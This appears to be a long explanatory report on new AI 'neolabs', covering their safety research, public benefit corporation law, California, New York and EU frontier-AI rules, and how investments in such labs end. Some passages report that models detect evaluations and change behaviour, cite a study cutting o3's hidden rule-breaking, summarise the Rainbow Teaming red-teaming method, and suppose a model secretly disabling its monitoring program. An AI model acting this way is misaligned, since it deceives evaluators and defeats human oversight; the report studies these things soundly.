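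SSI could answer that publishing its research would help less careful competitors. That is a fair reason to keep a training method secret, but a lab can let a government institute test a model without publishing the method. Likomanova's account suggests that neolabs may also value privacy for the less admirable reason that it helps them avoid oversight. She counts it in their favour that they are "experimenting rapidly in stealth" while frontier labs have to deal with "growing safety and regulatory demands".

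A lab without users also learns less about how its systems fail. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If the lab tries 1,000 conversations, it has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. A product with a million conversations a day would produce about ten cases a day. *Thinking Machines*, a profile of the lab by its investor Lightspeed, gives learning from real-world use as a reason for the lab to develop research and products together. Sutskever's more recent interest in gradual release moves him closer to this position.

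The counterargument is that this kind of learning works only while mistakes are small enough to survive. People can correct a chatbot after ten bad answers, but they might not get the chance to correct a superintelligent system after a serious mistake. David Silver proposes learning from simulations instead. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an interview with WIRED, he says that researchers will be able to watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Simulations are safer than real use and can produce any number of rare cases. But Bengio and colleagues note that current models can already detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. An agent may therefore be kind to weaker beings in a simulation only because it recognises the simulation.

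SSI's approach therefore seems safest for systems that could do irreversible harm, and wasteful for weaker ones. A lab could release its weaker models and hold back the strongest, which is roughly what the frontier labs say they do. But they still have to decide which models to hold back while customers are waiting.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Discovery Loop and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and OpenAI's for-profit company became one in October 2025. Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, where the law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

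Suppose a lab's directors can release a model now or spend six months and $500 million on more safety tests. In an ordinary company, they would have to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. They often could, since a disaster would hurt the share price. The structure of a public benefit corporation also protects directors who justify the delay by its benefit to the public, even if shareholders never recover the money.

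It does little to force that choice on them. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest must have, and courts generally defer to directors who are informed and have no personal stake in the decision. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares between them, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. At the $10 billion valuation Discovery Loop planned in September, 2 percent is worth $200 million. A member of the public harmed by the company's AI can't sue under this rule. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report. Shareholders with a majority of the voting shares can also remove the public benefit from the charter.

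The wording of a company's public benefit also matters. Dean says Discovery Loop's mission is to automate research "to accelerate discoveries and progress". If its charter says the same, directors who rush a release could claim to be serving the public benefit.

A charity is bound to its purpose more tightly than a public benefit corporation, because it has no shareholders' interests to weigh and a state attorney general can take it to court if it abandons that purpose. Much of the opposition to OpenAI's conversion was over this difference. Critics said the conversion would leave the public without legal recourse if the company put profit first, while OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise capital. In the final arrangement, the non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, which is a stronger protection than public benefit corporation status provides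 by itself.

### Published safety research

SSI has published almost nothing, so there are no safety results for outsiders to assess. Thinking Machines promised at its launch to help prevent misuse of models, share good practices, and release code and data for outside researchers, according to Data Phoenix. It has since released Inkling with safety test results, including some unflattering ones. AMI says its systems will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", but its papers on planning measure how often a robot succeeds, not whether guardrails work.

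Recursive's founders have a longer record. Clune cites three papers, all from before the company existed. The best known, *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), describes a program that writes prompts meant to make a model misbehave, keeps the best ones of each type, and varies them to find more. Its attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against every model the team tested, and training a model on the successful attacks made further attacks much less likely to work. This is useful work, but superalignment is about failures that neither a person nor another model can recognise, and the program finds only recognisable ones.

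The most ambitious safety paper from an organisation outside the frontier labs comes from LawZero. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that predicts what will happen and has no goals of its own:

1. A program rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. "This drug is safe" becomes "a blogger wrote in March that this drug is safe". Only such things as measurements, computations and proofs count as direct evidence.
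2. A model learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given all this evidence. A second model suggests intermediate explanations, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a theorem.
3. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if giving it raises the predicted odds of harm too much.

The test in the third step is

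excess risk = ln(odds of harm if it answers) − ln(odds of harm if it stays silent)

If answering raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the excess is about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system would not answer.

During training, nothing that happens after the model answers can affect its score. Pleasing the man with the heart medicine wouldn't raise that score, so the model would just estimate how much stopping the medicine raises his risk. A predictor could still be dangerous by chance, but it would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster requires 50 such errors, and that an otherwise accurate predictor has an independent 10 percent chance of making each one. The chance that it makes all 50 is 1 in 10⁵⁰.

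Real errors may not be independent, since one flaw in a network could cause all 50. The paper's proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for this assumption, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test it. Bengio and colleagues also haven't built the program for the first step, which may be very hard at the scale of the internet. The guarantee is relative to what the evidence shows, so it doesn't cover unrecorded hazards, and it excludes misuse and honest mistakes. *AI Safety* (2026), a separate paper, treats the design as one part of a larger system and recommends adding independent checks and operational controls.

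Bengio told Fortune in January that his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He has since extended the design to agents, which most customers want. Critics quoted in the introduction to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* doubt that the design would be as solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late. Their concern about timing is reasonable, because the paper so far contains a careful argument but no trained system.

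The frontier labs have published far more experimental work. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that special training cut hidden rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent, though part of the drop may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. By April 2026, Anthropic's agents were designing safety experiments in the supervision project described earlier. OpenAI's *Safety* page has a November 2026 entry on a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and one from ten days earlier on new protections for teenagers. Much of the 2025 work studied misbehaviour in artificial tests, while the 2026 work deals more with systems already in use. Counting publications would be misleading because such pages mix research with company news.

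This comparison is somewhat unfair to neolabs, which are younger and have a few dozen employees, while the frontier labs have thousands. But LawZero is younger than SSI and has much less money, yet it has published a proposal detailed enough for others to criticize. SSI's lack of published safety work is therefore mostly a choice.

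## Which safety rules apply to a lab that has released nothing?

Safe Superintelligence can keep its safety work private because the main AI safety laws put their heaviest duties on companies with large sales or a model on the market. The three laws that matter most to neolabs are the EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025; California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026; and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

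All three use training compute to identify powerful models. The costs below are based on October's H100 rental price and the chip speed from the first section.

| Training operations | Legal meaning | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU: a model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose | $190,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU: regulators presume "systemic risk" | $19 million |
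| 10²⁶ | California and New York: a "frontier model" | $190 million |

Thinking Machines' Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in its initial training, just over the EU's upper threshold and about a ninth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Reflection's Beam is probably below the American threshold too. Its main reinforcement learning run would have reached 10²⁶ operations only if each chip had worked about ten times as fast as the H100 in the example.

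### California

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to developers of general models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model that keeps learning could cross the line while already in use. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. It must then:

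- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- let employees who work on safety incidents report serious dangers without retaliation
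- publish a short report when it releases a model, covering such things as intended uses and restrictions.

Only the last duty depends on release, which means giving the model to a third party for something other than developing or testing it.

The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using models internally and the protection of unreleased models from theft. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these companies.

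No neolab with known revenue meets the $500 million test. Mistral comes closest, with about $400 million a year. A lab that went from no sales to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. If AMD completes its purchase of World Labs, however, AMD's revenue will count toward the test, and World Labs would be a large developer from the day it started training a frontier model.

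### New York

New York first planned a test much better suited to neolabs. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A single run of 10²⁶ operations costs more than that at October's price, so the act would have covered almost any lab that trained a frontier model, even one without customers.

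Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amendments replaced the compute test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

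The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. It has no whistleblower section. Large developers must also register with the state and, if they are private companies, name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. A neolab without revenue doesn't have to register, so this rule wouldn't reveal who owns a secretive one.

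### The European Union

The EU regulates general-purpose models mainly as products. A company takes on duties when it places a model on the EU market, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, up to a maximum of €15 million for a company without revenue.

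A lab that plans a European release has to meet some obligations before it launches the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The guidelines also call for developers to manage risks from the start of that run.

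A lab that plans no release has a good argument that the EU AI Act places no obligations on it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8), which AGORA reproduces, also exempts research and testing before release, except tests in real-world conditions.

The rules are less clear when a company uses a finished model only internally. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, exempts purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the rules (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls the coverage of internal use an open question. He concludes that the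 Act probably does apply when a company uses an AI system internally, unless it built and uses the system only for scientific research. His employer, Apollo Research, acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

### Federal action in the United States

No federal statute had overridden the state laws by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three federal attempts to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules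 would override some state AI laws.

Federal pressure may still affect state AI laws without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As introduced, it would also stop states from adding new duties for developers in those areas. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, wants to let states keep stricter rules. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee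 this Summer*, 2026).

### One lab under all three laws

Suppose a San Francisco lab has raised $2 billion, has no revenue and plans no release. It trains a language model with 500 billion parameters on 50 trillion pieces of text:

6 × 500 billion × 50 trillion = 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The run costs about $285 million at October's price. Afterwards, the lab's researchers use the model to write code and design experiments.

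| Duty | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical incidents | Yes | Only if it trains or runs the model there | No |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Only if it trains or runs the model there | No |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a safety framework | No | No | No |
| Tell regulators about the risks of internal use | No | No | No |

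The EU column covers the case where nobody uses the model in Europe. If the lab opened a Paris office where researchers used it only for experiments, the research exemption would probably still apply. If the office's recruiters also used it to sort job applications, the lab would have a much weaker claim to the exemption, because the Commission treats internal use that affects people's rights in the EU as placing a model on the market. The lab would then probably have to meet all the duties for a model with systemic risk.

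The Californian duties are also weaker than they look. For example, a lab whose model secretly switches off a program that researchers use to monitor it must report the incident if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the lab makes that judgement itself, and SB 53 sets no fine for a small developer that gets it wrong. The whistleblower rule may have more force, because an employee can sue and recover legal fees. However, a late amendment removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the rule protects only employees whose job includes handling such risks, who may be very few in a lab of 50 people.

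Real neolabs could soon be in this position. Nvidia's reported investment in Safe Superintelligence would be enough to rent 60,000 chips for a year. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

### Why lawmakers chose these tests

Regulators favor compute as a test because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for ability but found no better test that was as simple. California's legislators also wanted companies to know early whether the law covers them.

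Legislators included the revenue test to spare small companies, writing in SB 53's findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether an ordinary company can afford a compliance team, but a poor one for neolabs, which can have billions of dollars and no sales. New York's original test would have measured their resources better.

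The EU had a different reason for its exemption. According to the Act's recitals (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

All these definitions also fit language models better than some of the systems neolabs want to build. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained only to predict weather, model physical systems or play games isn't general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ operations. Accelerated Understanding's physics model may therefore fall outside the rules, however large it becomes. Ineffable Intelligence's planned agent would learn from its own experience instead of human text, so its lawyers could argue that it wasn't "trained on a broad data set", as SB 53 requires. The EU rules could still cover such an agent if it proved able to do many different tasks. California's law has no equivalent provision, although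 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

### Voluntary commitments

A few young labs have gone further than the law required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and Cohere joined the frontier labs in promising to publish safety frameworks. Magic, a startup that trains coding models, published one that July. It promised that once its models passed a set score on a programming benchmark, it would put tests for dangerous abilities in place before developing the models much further or releasing any. This trigger suits a lab without products because it depends on what the model can do rather than on who can use it.

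Mistral and Cohere also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. According to Pistillo, developers under the code tell regulators how they have used a model, including whether it helped build or test other models. They also treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set warning thresholds for this ability, which Recursive and Discovery Loop are trying to build.

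Thinking Machines and Reflection published safety results with their first models, but labs normally publish a model card when they release a model, and the card reveals little about the work they keep private. Safe Superintelligence has published no safety framework and no outside tests of its models. Nvidia looked at the company's research before investing, but that was not a safety test.

### Should the rules cover internal use?

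The main argument for covering internal use is that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. Someone could steal it, or it could help build a more capable successor that nobody outside knows about. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. At a lab that never releases anything, this period of internal use continues indefinitely. California's legislators accepted the argument for large developers, but the danger does not depend on a developer's revenue.

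The main argument against applying safety rules to labs that have released nothing is the burden on small research groups. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers must first work out whether they have an "AI system" or an "AI model" in the legal sense, which is itself uncertain. A university team can exceed the EU's lower threshold for about $190,000 and may have no lawyer. Researchers might avoid useful experiments to stay clear of the rules.

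That objection is strong for a training run of 10²³ operations but weak for one of 10²⁶. A lab that can spend $190 million on one training run can afford to write a confidential summary of the risks every three months. If two employees did this at a cost of $1 million a year, it would add about half a percent to the cost of the run. Extending that one duty to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would close much of the gap without affecting small groups.

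A fixed compute threshold may not work for long, however. If neolabs' research made training 14 times as efficient, as in the earlier example, a training run that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need only about 7 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Regulators could lower the thresholds, but the rules would then cover many harmless projects. They could instead test what models can do, but they would need access to models that labs keep private.

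California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which would bar new state obligations about risk transparency, California probably couldn't add a duty to report on internal risks, but it could under Trahan's version.

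## How do investments in neolabs end?

Investors in a startup usually get their money back when another company buys it or it lists its shares on a stock exchange. Most neolabs are less than three years old and have been neither bought nor listed, so the evidence comes from a few deals. The oldest of these deals date from 2024, before anyone used the word "neolab".

### The deals of 2024

That year, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each took over the team of a well-known AI startup without buying the startup itself. In such a "reverse acquihire":

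1. The large company pays the startup for a licence to its technology.
2. It hires the founders and many of the researchers.
3. The startup passes most of the fee on to its investors and to staff who own shares.
4. The people who are left carry on running the company.

The arrangement is quick and can avoid a long merger review, but regulators can still treat it as a merger. Britain's competition authority did so with Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, and then cleared it.

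According to Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns*, Inflection had raised $1.5 billion, mainly on the reputations of its founders Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman. Press reports said Microsoft paid about $650 million and investors would get back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. The fee alone can't have covered that, since even 1.1 times $1.5 billion is $1.65 billion. The other $1 billion would have had to come from Inflection's unspent cash and computing credits, or from shares in what was left of the company. Inflection stopped competing for consumers and now sells AI to businesses.

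Adept, which was building AI to operate other software, had raised about $415 million. Amazon hired its chief executive and most of his team, and reportedly paid about $330 million for a licence. If investors received all of it, they got back about 80 percent of their money, plus a share of any remaining cash. The few people who stayed stopped trying to train their own large models because they would have had to raise much more money.

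Character.AI made far more for its backers. Noam Shazeer co-founded it in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. 虎嗅网's *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, and that users downloaded its app more than 1.7 million times in the first week. But its chatbots were expensive to run, and it faced pressure over harmful content. In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence and for Shazeer's return. Character.AI still runs its app, mostly on models that other companies trained. In late 2025, it barred under-18s from open-ended chats after families sued over harm to teenagers.

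Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months after the deal (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Google's $2.7 billion wasn't wasted, since it also got a licence and other researchers, and Shazeer co-led Gemini while he was there. But a company that pays for a team can't stop its members from leaving, and future buyers will probably take that into account.

### Purchases in 2026

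Google has nevertheless considered another deal of the same kind. In August 2026, it was in talks to pay about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology and to hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents, and Google wanted to improve its coding models.

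The German software company SAP bought Prior Labs outright. Prior Labs trains models that make predictions from tables, such as a company's sales records, a type of data that language models don't handle especially well. The companies announced the deal in May 2026, and SAP (2026) reported its completion on 17 July, 18 months after the lab's launch.

The headline figure of more than €1 billion is what SAP has committed to invest in Prior Labs over the next four years, or about €250 million a year for researchers, chips and data. It doesn't include the purchase price, which SAP hasn't disclosed. Index.vn's *SAP bets $1.16B on 18-month-old German AI lab* relays a report by the news site Pathfounders that SAP paid almost entirely in cash, with well over half a billion dollars going upfront to the three founders. Prior Labs raised a seed round of about €9 million, so its investors very likely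 did well too.

Prior Labs keeps its name, leadership and research agenda under SAP and will go on publishing its models, according to Tech.eu's *SAP acquires Prior Labs just 18 months after launch in €1B deal* (2026). That is a much better outcome for the research than Adept's. In NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West*, Joshi and colleagues call SAP's purchase the clearest recent example of a wave of acquisitions by companies that want a specific capability. They invest in specialised labs and would profit from such a wave, but AMD's agreement in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion supports their claim.

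| Lab | Buyer | Last valuation | Reported payment | Payment ÷ valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, 2024 | $4 billion | $650 million | 0.16 |
| Adept | Amazon, 2024 | About $1 billion | $330 million | 0.33 |
| Character.AI | Google, 2024 | $1 billion | $2.7 billion | 2.7 |
| World Labs | AMD, agreed in 2026 | $5 billion | $8.2 billion | 1.6 |

World Labs' most recent investors would make a profit of about 64 percent, and those who invested at lower valuations would make more. AMD was already a shareholder, so it had probably seen more of the research than an outside bidder would have. Both labs that fetched more than their last valuation had a product on the market, but so did Inflection, so having one didn't guarantee a good price.

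### Founders who leave without a deal

Investors receive nothing when a competitor hires a lab's researchers individually, as Meta and OpenAI did with three co-founders of Thinking Machines. Keegan reported in *Two cofounders leave Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI* that two of them, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and took their colleague Sam Schoenholz with them.

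Thinking Machines and OpenAI described Zoph's exit differently, though both accounts could be true. Mira Murati, the lab's chief executive, wrote that it had parted ways with him, while Fidji Simo of OpenAI wrote that the hires had "been in the works for several weeks" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026)). Seven months later, Zoph left OpenAI for Google, where he will work on Gemini as a vice-president of research (IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026)). He had worked at both companies before joining Thinking Machines.

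Meta reportedly approached Murati in 2025 about buying the whole company, and she declined. A sale would have brought the investors some money, but they were paid nothing for the people who left. The lab has since been negotiating a valuation more than three times the one at which they invested.

### Closures, write-downs and listings

None of the 12 labs on Etzioni's list appears to have closed by early December 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, because a well-funded lab can fail for years before anyone outside notices. Suppose a lab raises $1 billion and spends $300 million a year. Even if its main idea fails in the first year, it can operate for two more years without raising more money.

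Venture funds usually value their shares at the price of the last completed round, so they don't have to record a loss between rounds. When Thinking Machines failed to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, its last completed round still valued it at $12 billion, according to 新浪科技's translation of the Leonis Capital report, so its investors had nothing to write down. A fund can mark its shares down earlier if it thinks the price is too high, but it has little reason to hurry, since it may want to use those valuations to raise its next fund.

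The companies that have successfully gone public so far were past the neolab stage and already selling AI models when they listed. The Chinese model makers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic listed in New York in November.

### What a team is worth

According to the Leonis report, the talent at these labs puts a floor under investors' losses. If the research fails, somebody will still pay for the researchers. Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio gives a rough idea of a high price, at about $400 million for eight people, or $50 million each. That price also bought software and probably reflected unusual skills, so most teams would fetch less. But even at this generous rate, the floor protects cheap labs much better than expensive ones:

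| | Small lab | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 20 | About 50 |
| Value of the team at $50 million each | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Money raised | $100 million | $8 billion |
| Team's value as a share of money raised | 1,000% | 31% |
| Valuation | $500 million | $32 billion |
| Team's value as a share of valuation | 200% | 8% |

The small lab is hypothetical. The figures for Safe Superintelligence use its 2025 valuation, which predates Nvidia's latest investment, and the lower estimate of its funding.

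A lab's unspent cash belongs to its shareholders. If Safe Superintelligence were sold today with $5 billion in the bank, its investors might recover nearly everything they put in. If it were sold after two years of large training runs, they would get little more than what a buyer would pay for the team. That price doesn't grow in proportion to the lab's valuation, because doubling the valuation from $32 billion to $64 billion doesn't double the number of researchers or make each one twice as useful to a buyer like Google.

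Several things can lower the floor. A buyer needs the staff to agree to the deal, so it may spend much of its budget on their new pay packages and leave less for the investors. Researchers may refuse to join the buyer, since they consider more than the size of an offer, according to The Information's *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*. They may also leave before the lab agrees to a sale, as some did at Thinking Machines. The price of talent also depends on how many researchers are available. If 30 labs ran out of money in the same year, buyers could choose among hundreds of researchers and would probably have less to spend because of the same slump. Leonis claims only that the floor helps justify valuations at the lower end of the market, which seems about right.

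### The sceptical case

Etzioni calls his 12 labs "Virgin Unicorns" because they are worth more than $1 billion each but have no product or revenue. He counts Tinker and Marble as limited research releases rather than products, which was a bit harsh when he wrote and is harsher now. He thinks investors are "pricing CVs, not products". Nearly all the founders come from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford, and about four-fifths have doctorates. Each lab argues that today's language models aren't enough and that it knows what is missing, and Etzioni regards this thesis as the lab's product.

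He also quotes two other sceptics, Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree and the journalist Derek Thompson. Marks described the investors' attitude as "lottery-ticket thinking", in which the size of the prize distracts people from the odds. Thompson reported that one investor had called a meeting with Thinking Machines "the most absurd pitch meeting", because Murati couldn't answer questions about what she was building.

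Etzioni rejects the usual comparison with the dot-com bubble. Companies such as Pets.com had products that people could buy, and they failed because they lost money on them. He prefers three more recent examples of famous founders who raised money before they had anything to sell:

- Magic Leap raised $3.5 billion over nine years to make augmented-reality glasses, which sold badly.
- Quibi, a service for short videos, raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months.
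- Inflection raised its $1.5 billion and lost its team to Microsoft.

Inflection, the only AI lab of the three, fits the pattern least well. If the press reports were right, its investors didn't lose money, while Quibi's lost most of theirs. This supports Leonis's point about talent, because nobody needed Quibi's staff as badly as Microsoft needed Inflection's.

Etzioni's best comparison is with biotechnology, where companies also spend years on research that will probably fail. He cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, yet together the 319 created over $100 billion in value for shareholders, or roughly $300 million per company. That result alone would support investing in neolabs, but Etzioni objects that biotech investors pay in stages as results come in and expect most drugs to fail, while neolab investors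 hand over a large sum at once and "price for success". He overstates the contrast, because some neolab rounds are also paid in tranches, but he is right that neolab prices assume success.

### Railways and telecoms

The Leonis report makes a different sceptical argument, which would hold even if AI becomes as important as its supporters expect. Telecoms companies laid the cables that made the internet possible, and many of them went bankrupt, including WorldCom and Global Crossing in 2002. So many companies had built networks at once that they had to sell capacity for very little. This benefited their customers and the later companies that built profitable businesses on those networks.

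If five neolabs find a cheaper way to train models within a few months of one another, they will compete on price, and most of the benefit will go to the people who use the models. Even if only one lab finds it, that lab may not keep its advantage for long, since its researchers can take what they know to a competitor.

Railways were a more mixed investment than sceptics usually admit. Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies investment manias, found that the British railway boom of the 1830s gave investors better returns than the market as a whole. The larger boom of the 1840s ruined people. Early investors in an important technology can therefore do well, and their success may tempt others to overpay.

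Investors in a failed neolab are also left with less than investors in a bankrupt railway. The railway still has its track, which a new owner can buy cheaply and run at a profit. The neolab has mostly spent its money on salaries and rented chips, leaving some code, perhaps some unpublished results, and a team that can leave.

### Would one new Anthropic be enough?

Investors usually reply that they need only one enormous success. Rosenberg and Kotite, in *The Rise of the NeoLab*, point to OpenAI and Anthropic as "existence proofs", and Etzioni acknowledges that Anthropic would have been on his list in 2022. According to Tomlin's *Anthropic and SpaceX are worth more than 1,000 top cryptos* (2026), Anthropic was worth $1.48 trillion by 1–2 December 2026.

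For neolab investors as a group, the reply works easily. Leonis counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 labs. Suppose one of them becomes another Anthropic, the other 118 return nothing, and the winner needs as much money on the way as Anthropic had raised by June 2026:

- share of the winner needed to repay the $94.3 billion: 94.3 ÷ 1,480 ≈ 6 percent
- share needed to repay the later $124.3 billion as well: 218.6 ÷ 1,480 ≈ 15 percent

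Outside investors would almost certainly own more than 15 percent of such a company.

Venture funds aim to do better than break even, however. Etzioni assumes that early investors want ten times their money. His 12 labs have a combined valuation of $127 billion, so if only one survives, it has to be worth about $1.3 trillion. Anthropic is worth more than that, but Etzioni leaves out dilution. If later rounds halve the early investors' stake, the winner has to be worth $2.5 trillion, and a lab worth as much as Anthropic is today would return only 5.8 times their money. To break even on average, they would need at least a 17 percent chance of one such success among the 12.

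That calculation assumes an investor who owns the same percentage of every lab. A fund that puts $100 million into each of them, $1.2 billion in total, cares a great deal about which one wins. With the same dilution:

- If Safe Superintelligence wins, from a valuation of $32 billion, the fund gets $2.3 billion, or 1.9 times its money.
- If AMI wins, from $3.5 billion, the fund gets $21 billion, or nearly 18 times its money.

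Most funds own shares in only a few of the labs. One new Anthropic would repay the investment in the whole group, but a fund that backs three of the 12 would probably not own shares in it.

The chance that a neolab becomes another Anthropic is much harder to estimate than what it would be worth if it did. Anthropic started in 2021, when it had few serious competitors. A neolab that reaches the frontier today has to win customers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, unless it finds a market that none of them serves. Anthropic's own value is also unstable. Its market value fell by about $270 billion between its first day of trading and early December, more than twice the combined value of Etzioni's 12 labs.

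### Four kinds of lab and four kinds of money

Leonis thinks the main problem is that the wrong investors are funding much of the research. It sorts the labs into four groups and names, for each group, a natural source of funding and a result those backers should wait for.

| Type of lab | Labs | Share of money | Natural backers | Result to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign: costly and slow | 60 | 60% | States and very rich individuals | An ability that general AI labs can't copy within one funding cycle |
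| Strategic: costly but fast | 24 | 30% | Chip makers, cloud companies, defence contractors | Signed orders, or sales that cover their own costs |
| Venture: cheap and fast | 26 | 8% | Venture funds | Revenue within about 24 months |
| Grant: cheap but slow | 9 | 2% | Universities and charities | A tested result that an institution will pay to use |

States and strategic investors can accept a poor return on their shares because they also get something else from the lab, but a venture fund gets only the shares. By this reasoning, venture funds should invest only in the 26 labs that are most like software companies, such as those making small models or AI-generated media. Charities should pay for most of the safety research in the data, since it rarely leads to anything a fund could sell.

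Labs can change groups. A sovereign lab could become a strategic one if simulations replaced some of its slow physical tests or a breakthrough gave it something to sell early.

Leonis forecasts that neolabs will not all collapse together, and that each kind of investor will instead move towards the labs that suit it. This is plausible, partly because backers invest for different reasons. A venture fund may pull out when returns look poor, but that alone wouldn't stop a government from investing for national security. The purchases of 2026 also fit the forecast. SAP can use Prior Labs' models in its own software, and AMD, which sells chips, is taking over World Labs, whose field Leonis classes as sovereign.

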